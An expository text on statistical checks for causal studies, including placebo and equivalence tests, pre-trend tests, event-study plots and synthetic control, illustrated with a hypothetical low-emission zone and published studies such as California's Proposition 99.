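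Difference-in-differences is a special case in which the placebo outcome is the same outcome measured before the intervention, and the parallel trends assumption amounts to m = 1. Rohde and Hazlett also applied their method to survey comparisons for the job-training programme whose effect an experiment had measured. They report that reasonable assumptions give a range containing the experimental estimate. This is encouraging, but they already knew that estimate when they judged which assumptions were reasonable.

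Subtraction has an advantage after a placebo test has failed, because it gives the reader an estimate rather than only a warning of bias. But it works only if someone can defend a range for m, and a wide range for m will often produce a range of estimates that includes zero. A placebo test assumes less, because the two biases must occur together but can differ in size. An analyst who has seen the results of both procedures may be tempted to report the more flattering one.

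### Starting from the assumption that the design is flawed

Bayer and Urpelainen (2016) asked whether democracies were more likely to adopt feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable power. Their placebo outcomes were climate policies that appealed less to voters and that few countries had adopted. According to the notes by Eggers and colleagues, one placebo estimate was larger than the main effect. The study still passed that test because the standard error was so large that the estimate did not differ significantly from zero.

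Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue that results like this come from testing the wrong hypothesis. In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the placebo effect is zero, and it is rejected only on strong evidence, so the test is easier to pass with less data. They propose starting instead from the null hypothesis that the data are inconsistent with a valid design, and requiring the researcher to provide evidence against it.

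A researcher running an *equivalence test* first chooses an equivalence range, within which a difference is too small to matter. In the simplest version, the study passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the placebo estimate lies entirely inside the range. Suppose the department will tolerate a placebo effect of up to 6 percent in either direction, half the claimed effect on asthma, and the estimate for urinary infections is −3 percent. With a standard error of 11 points, the interval runs from about −21 to +15, so the study passes an ordinary test but fails the equivalence test. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the interval runs from about −5.5 to −0.5. The study then fails the ordinary test, because the estimate is significantly different from zero, but passes the equivalence test, because the whole interval is inside the range.

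In a very large sample, a study can fail a placebo test because of a difference too small to matter. Brady and McNulty used data on millions of voters to study whether moving polling places in Los Angeles reduced turnout. Before the move, the average distance to the polling place differed by 0.034 miles, or 60 yards, between the affected precincts and the others. The difference was highly statistically significant, so the study failed the ordinary test of no difference. Hartman and Hidalgo instead tested whether the difference was within 0.2 standard deviations, about 98 yards, and the study passed comfortably.

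The test result then depends on the range, and a researcher could choose a wide one. Hartman and Hidalgo suggest defaults, such as 0.36 standard deviations, but they prefer that researchers report and defend the smallest range the data support. For the polling places, that range is 61 yards, and readers can judge whether a walk of 61 yards keeps people from voting. In a study of Indian village councils, the range for one variable was 210 households, which is harder to dismiss as negligible. Hartman (2020) later extended the approach to threshold designs in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*.

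Hartman and Hidalgo attribute to the statistician Ben Hansen the objection that small samples already put researchers at a disadvantage, because they also make the main effect harder to establish. They answer that this is no disadvantage to someone who wants to show that a policy had little effect. It also offers little protection when the placebo sample is much smaller than the main one, as it might be for satellite owners.

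Eggers and colleagues call equivalence testing a reasonable way to accommodate readers who mistake a weak pass for a strong one, but they would prefer to correct the mistake. They argue that an imprecise test is uninformative under either procedure, and that researchers who now have an incentive to hide significant placebo effects would gain an incentive to manufacture significant equivalence. They are right about imprecision. With a standard error of 11 points, no estimate could pass the department's equivalence test, so a failure would not be evidence about the zone. Hartman and Hidalgo accept that such a failure doesn't invalidate a design.

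A pass is more trustworthy in an equivalence test, and a failure is more trustworthy in an ordinary test. Suppose a sound study passes an equivalence test 80 percent of the time, and a study whose placebo bias is at the edge of the range passes at most 5 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the study is sound rather than biased by at least 0.80/0.05, or 16. If the error rates are reversed for an ordinary test, so that sound studies pass 95 percent of the time and biased ones 20 percent, a pass multiplies the odds by only 4.75. Someone looking for faults in a study can use the ordinary test, but someone who has to decide whether to rely on the study, and who may see only the word "passed", is better off with the equivalence test. Both tests still need the shared-bias assumption, because without it even a precise estimate of zero for urinary infections doesn't tell us about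 bias in other outcomes.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, meaning that the data fit the claim and that the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false. For a placebo test, the second condition roughly means having high power. If power is 0.2, a flawed analysis passes 80 percent of the time, so the test is not severe, whereas at a power of 0.95 it passes only 5 percent of the time.

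Mayo's account and the Bayes formula agree about which tests are worth running, but they can disagree about how well supported an analysis is after it passes. Suppose a reader already considers an analysis 95 percent likely to be sound, and it passes a test with power 0.2. By the formula, the reader should now be about 96 percent confident. Mayo, who does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, would object that the test has hardly probed the analysis and that most of that confidence was there before the test. This objection has little force if the reader has solid independent grounds for the 95 percent, such as knowing that a coin flip assigned the treatment, but it has more if the 95 percent rests only on the analyst's reputation or a fluent explanation.

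How severe a test is also depends on the flaw it is meant to detect. A precise estimate of zero effect on urinary infections severely tests the claim that no ward closure or shrinking population explains the fall in asthma. It doesn't test whether an asthma clinic opened that year, and the department would do better to phone the hospitals and ask.

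## Fit before the intervention

The usual check on a difference-in-differences estimate is to compare the same outcome in both groups in earlier years. If asthma admissions in the treated city and the comparison city moved together for years before the low-emission zone opened, the health department has some reason to think they would have kept doing so without it. Economists call a difference between the groups' earlier trends a *pre-trend*. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with a plot for inspecting pre-trends.

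### How to read an event-study plot

An *event-study plot* shows a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each year, before and after the intervention. Every estimate uses the same reference year, normally the last one before the intervention. For the zone, the analyst takes each year's gap in admissions between the two cities and subtracts the 2023 gap. The gap was 250 in 2023 and 130 in 2024, so the point for 2024 is −120, the same estimate as before. The point for 2023 is zero by construction. Here are two invented examples of how the earlier points could look.

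| History | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −4 | +7 | −5 | 0 | −120 |
| Drifting | +90 | +60 | +30 | 0 | −120 |

In the drifting history, the gap was already closing by 30 admissions a year. If it would have closed by another 30 in 2024 anyway, the zone's effect is a cut of 90, not 120.

When many places adopt a policy in different years, the analyst lines them up by years since adoption. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) does this for laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, which many US states adopted between 1969 and 1985. A single estimate for the whole period after adoption is −0.22 divorces per thousand people a year, with a standard error of 0.16, which looks like no effect. But plotting the estimates by year since adoption shows that divorces rose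 by about 0.3 per thousand in the first seven years and later fell to about 0.4 below the level expected without the law. The estimates for the years before adoption are close to zero.

The analyst usually draws the plot from a regression with a separate coefficient for each year before and after adoption. A *pre-trend test* checks whether the coefficients for the years before adoption differ significantly from zero, either one at a time or jointly. Roth examined 12 of the 70 papers closely. Five discussed the significance of individual coefficients and one reported a joint test, but none said how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

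Testing many coefficients one at a time produces false alarms. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues simulated data resembling the divorce records, with 14 coefficients for the years before adoption. When there was no pre-trend, at least one coefficient was significant in 43 percent of analyses. A stricter critical value that accounted for the 14 tests reduced this to 15 percent. Adding a bootstrap, which recalculates the critical value from resampled data, reduced it to the intended 5 percent, but the test then detected only 31 percent of the pre-trends built into the data.

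### What earlier years cannot show

A pre-trend test compares how outcomes in the two cities changed up to 2023, but the estimate depends on how they would have changed from 2023 to 2024 without the zone. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) points out that parallel trends in one period do not imply parallel trends in the other, so an analysis can pass the test and be wrong, or fail it and be right. An equivalence test is harder to pass with weak data, but it has the same limitation because it uses the same earlier years.

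An estimate can pass this check and still be wrong. Even with the steady history, the new asthma clinic could explain the whole estimate. If the clinic opened in January 2024, the month the zone began, no amount of earlier data would reveal the problem.

An analysis can fail the check for a harmless reason. Suppose a thunderstorm in 2021 set off a wave of asthma attacks in the comparison city. The gap between the cities shrinks sharply that year and then recovers. The coefficient for 2021 is significant, so the analysis fails the check, although the storm doesn't affect the change from 2023 to 2024.

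The regression can also create a pre-trend that isn't in the data. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2026), in *Pre-Testing in a DiD Setup using the did Package*, simulated groups that adopted a treatment in different years, with larger benefits for the groups that adopted earlier. Parallel trends held in every period. The standard regression still gave highly significant coefficients of 0.94 and 0.42 for two periods before treatment, because it mixed the effects of treatment at later dates into them. Their own method, which compares each adopting group with units that never adopt, found no sign of a pre-trend (p = 0.79).

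*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) gives probably the best reason to look at earlier years at all. A researcher who assumes parallel trends normally has a justification, for instance that neighbouring counties belong to the same regional economy. That justification implies similar movements before the policy as well as after it. If the counties clearly diverged in earlier years, the justification is wrong and the researcher has nothing left to support the assumption.

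For the zone, the reason might be that both cities have the same weather and flu seasons. Earlier years are a good test of that, but not of the further claim that nothing else changed in January 2024. The no-effect assumption from the previous section is usually safe for a pre-trend test, provided that drivers didn't replace their diesels in anticipation of the zone. The shared-bias assumption is doubtful, because it requires that whatever distorts the 2024 comparison also distorted earlier ones.

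A longer pre-intervention record helps detect some flaws. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, ten earlier periods are better than a few, partly because the groups had more opportunities to diverge. But Roth notes that extra years add little when only recent events could have influenced who got the treatment. For example, parallel trends before 2019 would not be reassuring in a study of COVID-19 cases.

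### How large a trend the test misses

Roth examined whether pre-trend tests in published work could detect a trend large enough to matter. He could use only 12 of the 70 papers, mostly because the data for the others were unavailable. For each, he kept the paper's own standard errors and number of periods, and assumed that the two groups had been diverging at a constant rate. He counted an analysis as passing if no pre-intervention coefficient was individually significant.

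He then calculated the slope of the drift that this test would detect 80 percent of the time, a level researchers generally regard as good power. The bias from such a drift was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. With a drift that the test would detect half the time, the bias in the worst case still exceeded the paper's estimate, and a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time.

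If a study estimates one coefficient before the policy and one after, with equal precision, a straight-line drift pushes them away from zero by the same amount in opposite directions. A drift that makes the earlier coefficient significant half the time therefore also makes the later one significant half the time, even when the policy did nothing. The analyst intended a false-finding rate of 5 percent, and this is ten times higher. Additional later years worsen the problem because the drift accumulates, while additional earlier years make the drift easier to detect.

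Roth acknowledges two limits to these results. If journals favour papers without significant pre-trends, his sample contains too many papers with weak tests. He also studied mainly straight-line drifts. A drift that steepens over time would be harder to detect relative to the bias it causes, and one that levels off would be easier.

### How keeping only the passes can enlarge the bias

A test that misses a drift might at least be expected to leave the bias as it was. Roth showed that the bias among analyses that pass can be larger than the average bias among all analyses with the same drift. With three periods, one of them the reference year, his formula is:

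E[later estimate | pass] = effect + drift bias + r × (E[earlier estimate | pass] − true earlier value)

Here r measures how much the later estimate tends to move when the earlier one does. It is 1/2 if the noise in each year is independent and equally large, because both estimates use the same reference year.

Suppose the department has records for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the zone had no effect, but the gap between the cities is closing by 49 admissions a year for other reasons. Each estimate has a standard error of 25, so an analysis passes the test if its estimate for 2022 is within about 49 of zero. The true value for 2022 is +49, so about half of all analyses would pass. The true value for 2024 is −49, so analysts who skipped the test would report, on average, that the zone had prevented 49 admissions.

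Among the analyses that pass, the estimate for 2022 averages about +29 instead of +49. Half of this 20-point difference arises because chance made the 2022 gap look too small, and half because chance made the 2023 gap look too large. The 2023 gap is also the baseline for the change to 2024, so if it is 10 too large, the fall afterwards looks 10 larger than it was. The average false effect among the passes is therefore −59, about a fifth worse than without the test.

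With a steeper drift of 70 admissions a year, 80 percent of analyses would fail the test, but those that passed would report an average false effect of about −88.

In most of the papers that Roth examined, passing the pre-trend test increased the bias from a straight-line drift. With a drift that the test detects half the time, the increase was as much as 103 percent of the original bias for the first period after treatment, and as much as 48 percent for the average over all later periods. He also proved that the bias always increases if the drift keeps going in one direction and the noise behaves similarly in every period. This proof doesn't cover drifts that change direction, such as the dip in earnings that researchers expect just before people enter job training. When parallel trends holds, passing an ordinary two-sided test adds no bias.

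Testing can still reduce average bias, because it also removes biased analyses. Suppose that half of all analyses have the drift of 49 and half have none. Without a test, the average false effect is about −25. With the test, about 34 percent of the analyses that pass still have the drift, and their average false effect is −59, so the average across all analyses that pass is slightly smaller, at about −20. But if nine in ten analyses have the drift, the average goes from −44 without the test to −49 with it. In this example, testing reduces average bias as long as fewer than about 77 percent of analyses have the drift.

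A pre-trend test can remove most false findings and still leave many among the analyses that pass. In a simulation in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the treatment had no effect and the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period. About 72 percent of all analyses had a significant result, compared with 25 percent of those that passed the test, still five times the intended 5 percent.

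### Three replies to Roth

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues accept Roth's reasoning but think that pre-trend tests usually do more good than harm. They imagine a pool of studies, only some of which have diverging trends, and derive the same kind of trade-off as in the example above. In their simulation, based on the divorce data, half the studies have a drift that the test detects half the time. Regression estimates from studies that pass the test are less biased than estimates made without it.

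That result depends partly on how the team built the flawed studies. All of them drift in a straight line before and after adoption, so there is always a pre-trend to detect. A study with a flaw like the new asthma clinic would pass the test as often as a sound study, and testing would not reduce the bias. The team says that a good pre-trend plot supports a causal claim without guaranteeing it. They also make the useful suggestion of judging the plot by comparing the uncertainty around the earlier points with the size of the later effects. In the divorce data, several effects soon after adoption are larger than any pre-trend the uncertainty bands would allow.

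Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the verdict of pass or fail with a range. In their best-known version, the violation of parallel trends after the intervention is at most a chosen multiple, M̄, of the largest violation before it:

|later violation| ≤ M̄ × largest |earlier violation|

In the drifting history, the gap changed by 30 admissions each year before the zone. Ignoring sampling error, M̄ = 1 allows a violation of up to 30 in either direction in 2024, so the zone's effect is between −150 and −90. At M̄ = 2 the range widens to −180 to −60, and at M̄ = 4 it reaches zero. The department can ask whether anything in 2024 could have disturbed the comparison four times as much as it was disturbed in any earlier year.

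Real applications add sampling error. *Mixtape-Exercises-Violations of PT*, a teaching exercise, uses data on the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. With M̄ = 0 (exact parallel trends), the interval for the first-year increase in insurance coverage is 2.6 to 5.8 percentage points. It widens to 0.3 to 8.1 with M̄ = 1.5 and to −0.8 to 9.2 with M̄ = 2. The interval therefore excludes zero if the later violation of parallel trends is at most 1.5 times as large as the worst earlier one, but not if it may be twice as large.

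These intervals improve on an ordinary pre-trend test. As *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains, noisy data make the test easier to pass but tend to make the intervals wider. Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for steady drifts, which assumes that the earlier trend continues but lets it bend by up to a chosen amount. If the drift of 30 a year continued into 2024, give or take 10, the zone's effect would be between −100 and −80.

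The bounds still depend on the earlier years to be a guide to the later one. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) objects that when earlier violations are small but uninformative, the range shrinks around an estimate that may be badly biased. In the steady history, the largest yearly change before 2024 is 12 admissions, so the range is −132 to −108 with M̄ = 1 and reaches zero only at M̄ = 10. It would be the same even if the new clinic, rather than the zone, caused the whole fall. The paper argues instead for a fixed limit on the violation, which the researcher sets without using the observed pre-trend. For the zone, the limit could be the number of admissions that a new clinic might prevent, but it is valid only if it is at least as large as the true violation.

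Mikhaeil and Harshaw keep the test but change what happens after it. The researcher chooses a threshold for the earlier violations. If the violations are below it, the researcher assumes that later ones are no more severe. If they are above it, the researcher assumes nothing about later violations and reports no estimate of the effect. With a threshold of 40 admissions a year, the drifting history passes and the bias in 2024 is at most 30. An estimate averaged over three years could have a bias of up to 60, because the bias could reach 30 in the first year, 60 in the second and 90 in the third. With a threshold of 20, the history would fail and the researcher would report no estimate.

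Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that their confidence intervals have the stated coverage among analyses that pass, if the sample is large and the true violation is not too close to the threshold. Their intervals address Roth's complaint about conventional ones, but are wider. They illustrate the procedure with a pilot programme in Vietnam that abolished district councils in some provinces. The analysis passes for educational and cultural programmes and for tap water, and both intervals include zero. It fails for agricultural extension centres, where the earlier trends had diverged too far, so they report nothing about the effect on those centres.

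The replies differ in how they relate violations before the intervention to violations after it. Rambachan and Roth assume that the earlier violations always limit the later one, so a bad pre-trend widens the interval but never disqualifies the study. Mikhaeil and Harshaw argue that a bad enough pre-trend shows that the comparison cannot be trusted, and that no interval would be wide enough. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues consider the average bias across studies, so they need no such rule for an individual study. They argue that testing reduces this average if flawed studies show pre-trends often enough and sound studies are common enough.

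A department with only one estimate would learn more from the range than from the word "passed", because the range shows how wrong the 2024 counterfactual would have to be for the finding to disappear. But Mikhaeil and Harshaw are right that some histories are too erratic to extrapolate from, and they acknowledge that their assumption is no easier to verify than parallel trends.

*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) instead checks whether the latest change is unusually large compared with the earlier ones. The two cities then do not have to have moved in parallel, as long as the size of their yearly divergence was stable. This check requires a long record because, if the zone had no effect and the yearly changes are comparable, the latest of four changes has a one in four chance of being the largest. That chance falls to 5 percent only with 19 earlier changes.

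### A kink that comes from the software

Readers of event-study plots look for a sudden jump or bend at the date of the intervention, because a gradual drift would not produce one. Econometricians have developed newer estimators for policies that different places adopt at different times, where the older regression can go wrong, as it did in Callaway and Sant'Anna's simulation. Roth (2026), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, warns that looking for a jump or bend can mislead readers with some of these estimators, because the software's default plots measure the points before and after the intervention against different reference years.

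Roth simulated 100 units, half of them treated, with no treatment effect and a steady upward drift in the treated group. The older method gave a roughly straight line. The default plot for Callaway and Sant'Anna's 2021 method was flat before treatment and sloped upwards after it. The default plot for Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method rose steadily and then dropped abruptly at the treatment date.

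The same thing happens if the gap between the two cities closes by 30 admissions every year and the zone does nothing.

| Year | Gap | Older regression | Callaway and Sant'Anna default | Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 340 | +90 | none | 0 |
| 2021 | 310 | +60 | −30 | −30 |
| 2022 | 280 | +30 | −30 | −60 |
| 2023 | 250 | 0 | −30 | −90 |
| 2024 | 220 | −30 | −30 | −75 |
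| 2025 | 190 | −60 | −60 | −105 |
| 2026 | 160 | −90 | −90 | −135 |

The older regression subtracts the 2023 gap from every other gap, which gives a straight line. Callaway and Sant'Anna's default compares each earlier year with the year before it, so every earlier point is −30. From 2024 on, it compares each year with 2023, so the drift accumulates and the plot bends. A reader could easily mistake the bend for the start of a policy effect. The third method compares the earlier years with 2020 but the later years with the average of 2020 to 2023, which produces the break between 2023 and 2024.

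The numbers in these plots are correct for what they measure, but it is a mistake to read them as if they all had the same reference year. Roth adds that bounds based on comparing the earlier and later points can go wrong for the same reason. For Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, a software setting fixes this by making the last year before treatment the reference for every point. For the other method, he suggests using the average of all the pre-treatment years as the reference for points both before and after treatment. That restores the straight line but forces the earlier points to average zero, so readers have to judge them by their slope, not their level. An overseer who receives an event-study plot should therefore ask which reference year each point uses.

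### Synthetic control and the value of a close fit

In difference-in-differences, the analyst aligns the treated and comparison cities in a single pre-intervention year, so their outcomes can still differ in the other earlier years. With a synthetic control, the analyst chooses weights to make the outcomes match across the earlier years. A close fit therefore partly results from choosing the weights, and its value as evidence depends on how hard it was to achieve.

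Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller justify relying on it with a *factor model*. With a single unmeasured trait, the model for city i in year t is:

Y(0) = common shock in year t + λₜ × μᵢ + noise

The trait μᵢ could be the amount of damp housing in city i, and λₜ is how much damp housing affects the outcome in year t, perhaps more in a wet year. A synthetic control can account for a changing λₜ if its mix of cities has the same amount of damp housing as the treated city.

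Let d be the difference in damp housing between the treated city and the mix, and eₜ the difference in their noise. Before the intervention, the gap between the city and the mix is λₜd + eₜ. If the fit is perfect, this gap is zero in every earlier year, so the noise must cancel the effect of the mismatch each time. That could happen by luck over two or three years, but it is unlikely over 25, because the mismatch would produce a larger gap in every wet year and random noise doesn't follow the weather. A close fit over a long period therefore suggests that d is small, and so is the bias after the intervention, λₜd.

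The algebra shows how quickly the mismatch shrinks. Multiplying each year's equation by λₜ and adding them up gives:

d = −Σ λₜeₜ / Σ λₜ²

If λₜ is around 1, the noise is typically 10 admissions and the weights are independent of the noise, then d is typically about 10/√T after T years, or 5 admissions after four years and 2 after 25. But in practice the analyst chooses the weights using the same noisy records, and a larger pool of donor cities offers more ways to make the noise cancel. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller's bound therefore tightens with more earlier years and loosens with more donors or more noise. The bound also assumes that the same traits drive outcomes after the intervention. A clinic that opens in 2024 adds a new influence that the earlier fit contains no information about.

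A perfect fit can arise by chance. As an extreme example, suppose there are 40 donor cities whose admissions differ from the treated city's purely by chance, and each is as likely to be higher as lower in any year. With ten years of data before the intervention, the probability that some mix of the 40 matches the treated city exactly is more than 99.9 percent. With 20 years it is one half, and with 30 it is about 1 in 1,900. A perfect match over ten years would be almost inevitable, so it would not be evidence that the mix can predict the treated city's later admissions.

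In 2024 the cities have new random fluctuations, so the match ends. The plot shows two lines that are identical until the year the zone opened and then separate, which looks like a strong policy effect. Dividing the error after the intervention by the error before it would make the effect look even stronger, because fitting the noise has reduced the earlier error to zero.

The best protection is to hold back some of the earlier years when choosing the weights. If the department has records from 2004, the analyst can choose the weights on data up to 2018 and see how well the mix predicts 2019 to 2023. Those five years are a real test because they weren't used to choose the weights. If the typical error is 3 admissions up to 2018 but 25 in the five years held back, the department should judge the fall of 120 against the 25. The analyst can also limit the donors to a few cities that resemble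 the treated one, which makes the weights less likely to fit noise.

Often no mix fits well, particularly when the treated city has been growing faster than all the others. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) handles this much as Rambachan and Roth do. The analyst sets a limit on how fast the treated unit could drift from its synthetic control, and widens the confidence interval to allow for the worst case within that limit. With a limit of 15 admissions a year, an estimate for the zone's second year must allow for a bias of up to 30 admissions.

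## Pretending that another place or date was treated

A synthetic control that matched the treated city closely up to 2023 may still miss in 2024, even if the low-emission zone did nothing. The health department can estimate how large such misses usually are from cities without a zone, because any 2024 gap between one of them and its own synthetic control is pure error. Abadie and Gardeazabal tried this on a single region in 2003. After estimating what terrorism cost the Basque economy, they ran the same analysis on Catalonia, a similar region with far less terrorism. Abadie and colleagues later turned the idea into a routine procedure in their study of Proposition 99, the Californian tobacco programme that took effect in January 1989.

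### Thirty-eight states without a programme

Abadie and colleagues excluded four states that started their own tobacco programmes before 2000, seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia. This left 38 states to compare with California. The mix of these states that best matched California up to 1988 was one third Utah, with the rest from Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. From 1989 to 2000, Californians each bought on average almost 20 fewer packs of cigarettes a year than the mix predicted.

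The placebo procedure then runs as follows.

1. Pretend that one of the 38 states, say Georgia, adopted the programme, and move California into the pool of comparison states.
2. Choose new weights so that a mix of the other states matches Georgia up to 1988.
3. Record the gap between Georgia and its mix in each year from 1989 to 2000.
4. Do the same for the other 37 states.

The resulting gaps are hard to compare because some states are hard to match. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person in every year before the programme, so no weighted average of other states can match it. Abadie and colleagues measure fit by averaging the squared yearly gaps. Up to 1988, this average was about 3 for California, 6 for the median comparison state and 3,437 for New Hampshire, whose synthetic control was typically off by about 59 packs per person a year.

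They handle this in two ways. One is to discard the states with a poor fit. Nineteen states remain if the limit is twice California's earlier error, and California's fall is by far the largest in that group. The other avoids choosing a limit by dividing each state's later error by its earlier one:

error ratio = average squared gap after 1988 / average squared gap up to 1988

California's ratio was about 130, the highest of all 39 states.

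### How first place becomes 0.026

Suppose a lottery had chosen which state got the programme, and the programme did nothing. Cigarette sales would have been the same whichever state won, so the 39 ratios would have been the same too, and the lottery would simply have picked one of them. The chance of picking the highest is 1/39, or 0.026. With J comparison units, the general formula is:

p = (number of units with a ratio at least as large as the treated unit's) / (J + 1)

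The count includes the treated unit itself. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) gives a short proof that this p-value is valid in samples of any size, provided the treated unit was actually chosen at random.

With J comparison units, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(J + 1). A department with 12 comparable cities could not get below 1/13, or 0.077, even if the zone had eliminated asthma, so its test would have no power at the usual 5 percent level. California had to rank first to reach that level, since second place would have given 2/39, or 0.051. Discarding poorly matched states widens the gaps between possible p-values, and with only 19 comparison states left, ranking first gives a p-value of exactly 0.05.

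A rank also doesn't show how far the top unit is ahead of the others. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, a tutorial that reruns the analysis, reports a ratio of 123.5 for California, followed by Georgia at 80.0, Virginia at 79.0 and Missouri at 70.9. The p-value would be the same for any California ratio above 80.0.

Georgia, one of the runners-up, has a ratio of 80, which would seem impressive on its own. Multiplying that ratio by Georgia's earlier mean squared error and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 11 packs a year after 1988. The figure is about 15 for Virginia and 20 for California. Georgia and Virginia have some of the highest ratios, so the errors were probably smaller in most other states. Still, errors this large in states without a programme are a reason to doubt that California's estimate of 20 packs is accurate to within two or three.

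California may have caused part of those misses. If it makes up 30 percent of a placebo state's mix, a true fall of 20 packs in California lowers the mix by 6, so the placebo state appears to smoke 6 packs more than expected. Abadie (2021) notes in a review of the method that such false gaps tend to have the opposite sign to the real effect. A test that counts only falls can therefore have considerably more power.

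### An unusual gap or a biased method

Researchers call both the California test and those in the earlier sections placebo tests, but a small p-value has the opposite meaning in the California study. When an analyst repeats the asthma analysis with urinary infections, a small p-value counts against the method, because the analysis produced an effect where there should be none. California's p-value of 0.026 supports the study's finding, because it means that the treated state stands out from the untreated ones. An overseer who reads "placebo test, p = 0.026" has to find out which kind of test the analyst ran.

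The fact that California stands out is evidence that something happened there beyond the method's ordinary errors. It doesn't show that Proposition 99 was the cause, just as ranking the treated city first wouldn't rule out a new asthma clinic as the cause of its result.

Placebo states can also help to detect bias, but for this purpose their average gap matters more than California's rank. If the 38 gaps averaged minus 8 packs, the method would be predicting too much smoking in general, and the estimated reduction in California would probably be too large as well. An average near zero rules out only errors that the method makes everywhere. To look for a bias specific to the treated place, the analyst can apply the method to that place and pretend that treatment began on a different date.

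### Moving the date

In 2015 the same three authors studied how reunification in 1990 affected income per head in West Germany. They had 16 industrialised countries for comparison, so ranking first among the 17 would give West Germany a p-value of 1/17, or 0.059. Their comparison mix was 42 percent Austria, 22 percent United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent Netherlands. In the 1980s, average income per head was $15,802 in the mix and $15,809 in West Germany, while the simple average for the 16 countries was $13,669.

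To test a *placebo date*, the analyst pretends that reunification came earlier, say in 1980, and chooses the weights using only data from before then. The analyst then checks whether West Germany and its mix stay close until the real reunification. If West Germany had already fallen behind the mix by 1989, some of the later gap is probably the same error continuing. Abadie calls this backdating and recommends it for judging the size and direction of the bias from an imperfect match.

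A placebo date tests the procedure more than the specific weights used in the main estimate, because the analyst has to choose new weights from a shorter record. Weights fitted to data up to 1979 might include less of Austria and more of Japan, and could fail where the original weights would not. The placebo period also has to end before anyone could have reacted to the coming event. If people may have anticipated it, Abadie advises moving the start of the intervention earlier in the main analysis too. This does little harm, because the method estimates a separate effect for each year, and a year without an effect will show only a small gap.

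The German mix already tracked West Germany's income from 1960, although the only income figure among the matching variables was the average for 1981 to 1990. Abadie attributes this to incomes in rich countries moving closely together. That shared movement makes the method work, but it also makes it easier to get a placebo period with little or no gap. A mix could share all the ups and downs of the world economy with West Germany and still give a poor estimate of the effect of a shock that hit West Germany alone.

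### Dropping one country at a time

A *leave-one-out check* removes one comparison unit, chooses new weights for the rest and estimates the effect again. In the German study, only five countries need to be removed in turn, because removing a country with no weight doesn't change the mix. If the estimated loss of income disappeared without Austria, the original estimate would depend on what happened in Austria after 1990.

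The Urban Institute's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy* (2017) puts placebo dates and leave-one-out checks under one heading, but the leave-one-out check is only a robustness check. It can show that an estimate depends on one country, but it is likely to miss a problem that several countries share.

Abadie raises the possibility that West Germany diverted demand and investment from its smaller neighbours to East Germany. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands make up 62 percent of the mix. If reunification had cost each of them 2 percent of its income, the mix would be about 1.2 percent too low and the study would understate West Germany's loss by that much. Dropping the neighbours one at a time does not rule out this error, because two of them always remain in the pool.

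### When nobody held a lottery

The figure of 1/39 is based on a hypothetical lottery that gave each state in the study an equal chance of treatment. In fact, Californians voted for Proposition 99, and smoking had been falling faster there than in the rest of the country for years. Abadie calls random assignment "a rather improbable setting" for studies of whole regions and treats the equal-chance lottery as a benchmark. Even the benchmark is hard to picture for German reunification, and he asks, "France would reunify with whom?" An analyst also cannot estimate each place's chance of treatment from data in which only one place was treated.

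Abadie and colleagues had already stated a weaker condition in 2010. The ranking is informative if, when the treatment has no effect, the treated place's gap is not expected to be unusual among the placebo gaps. Statisticians call the formal version *exchangeability*, which means that when the effect is zero, swapping the label "treated" between places would not change the joint distribution of the results. Assigning the treatment by lottery guarantees exchangeability, but without a lottery the analyst has to argue that it holds.

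One way to see how much depends on equal chances is to change them, as Firpo and Possebom do in a sensitivity analysis that Abadie cites. Suppose California was k times as likely to adopt the programme as each of the other 38 states. The p-value for first place is then its own chance of being picked:

p = k / (k + 38)

At k = 2 this is exactly 0.05, and at k = 5 it is 0.12. California was the first state in modern times to adopt a large tobacco programme, so a factor of two seems modest. Unequal chances of treatment distort the test most when the places most likely to act are also the ones where the method gives wrong estimates. That is a reasonable worry here, because a state whose residents are turning against smoking is more likely both to pass such a law and to see smoking fall without it.

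### One city and many possible histories

Hahn and Shi (2017), in *Synthetic Control and Inference*, raise an objection that doesn't depend on why a place was treated. They show that the placebo test's size can be wrong if we hold the treated place fixed and redraw the shocks.

In an invented example, the zone has no effect in any of 20 cities, but one city is small and its admissions fluctuate about three times as much as the others'. An analyst who ranks the raw gaps will find the small city first nearly half the time and each of the other 19 first less than 3 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate is still 5 percent on average if a lottery picks the treated city, but it is close to 50 percent if the small city is the one that opened a zone.

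In his review, Abadie favors treating the choice of treated unit as if it were made by lottery. He writes that the method is not meant to describe what other samples might have looked like, and that in many studies the sample is the whole population. Both positions are coherent, but a health department knows which city opened the zone. An error rate averaged over cities that might have opened one is little help to the department unless the city was actually chosen by lot.

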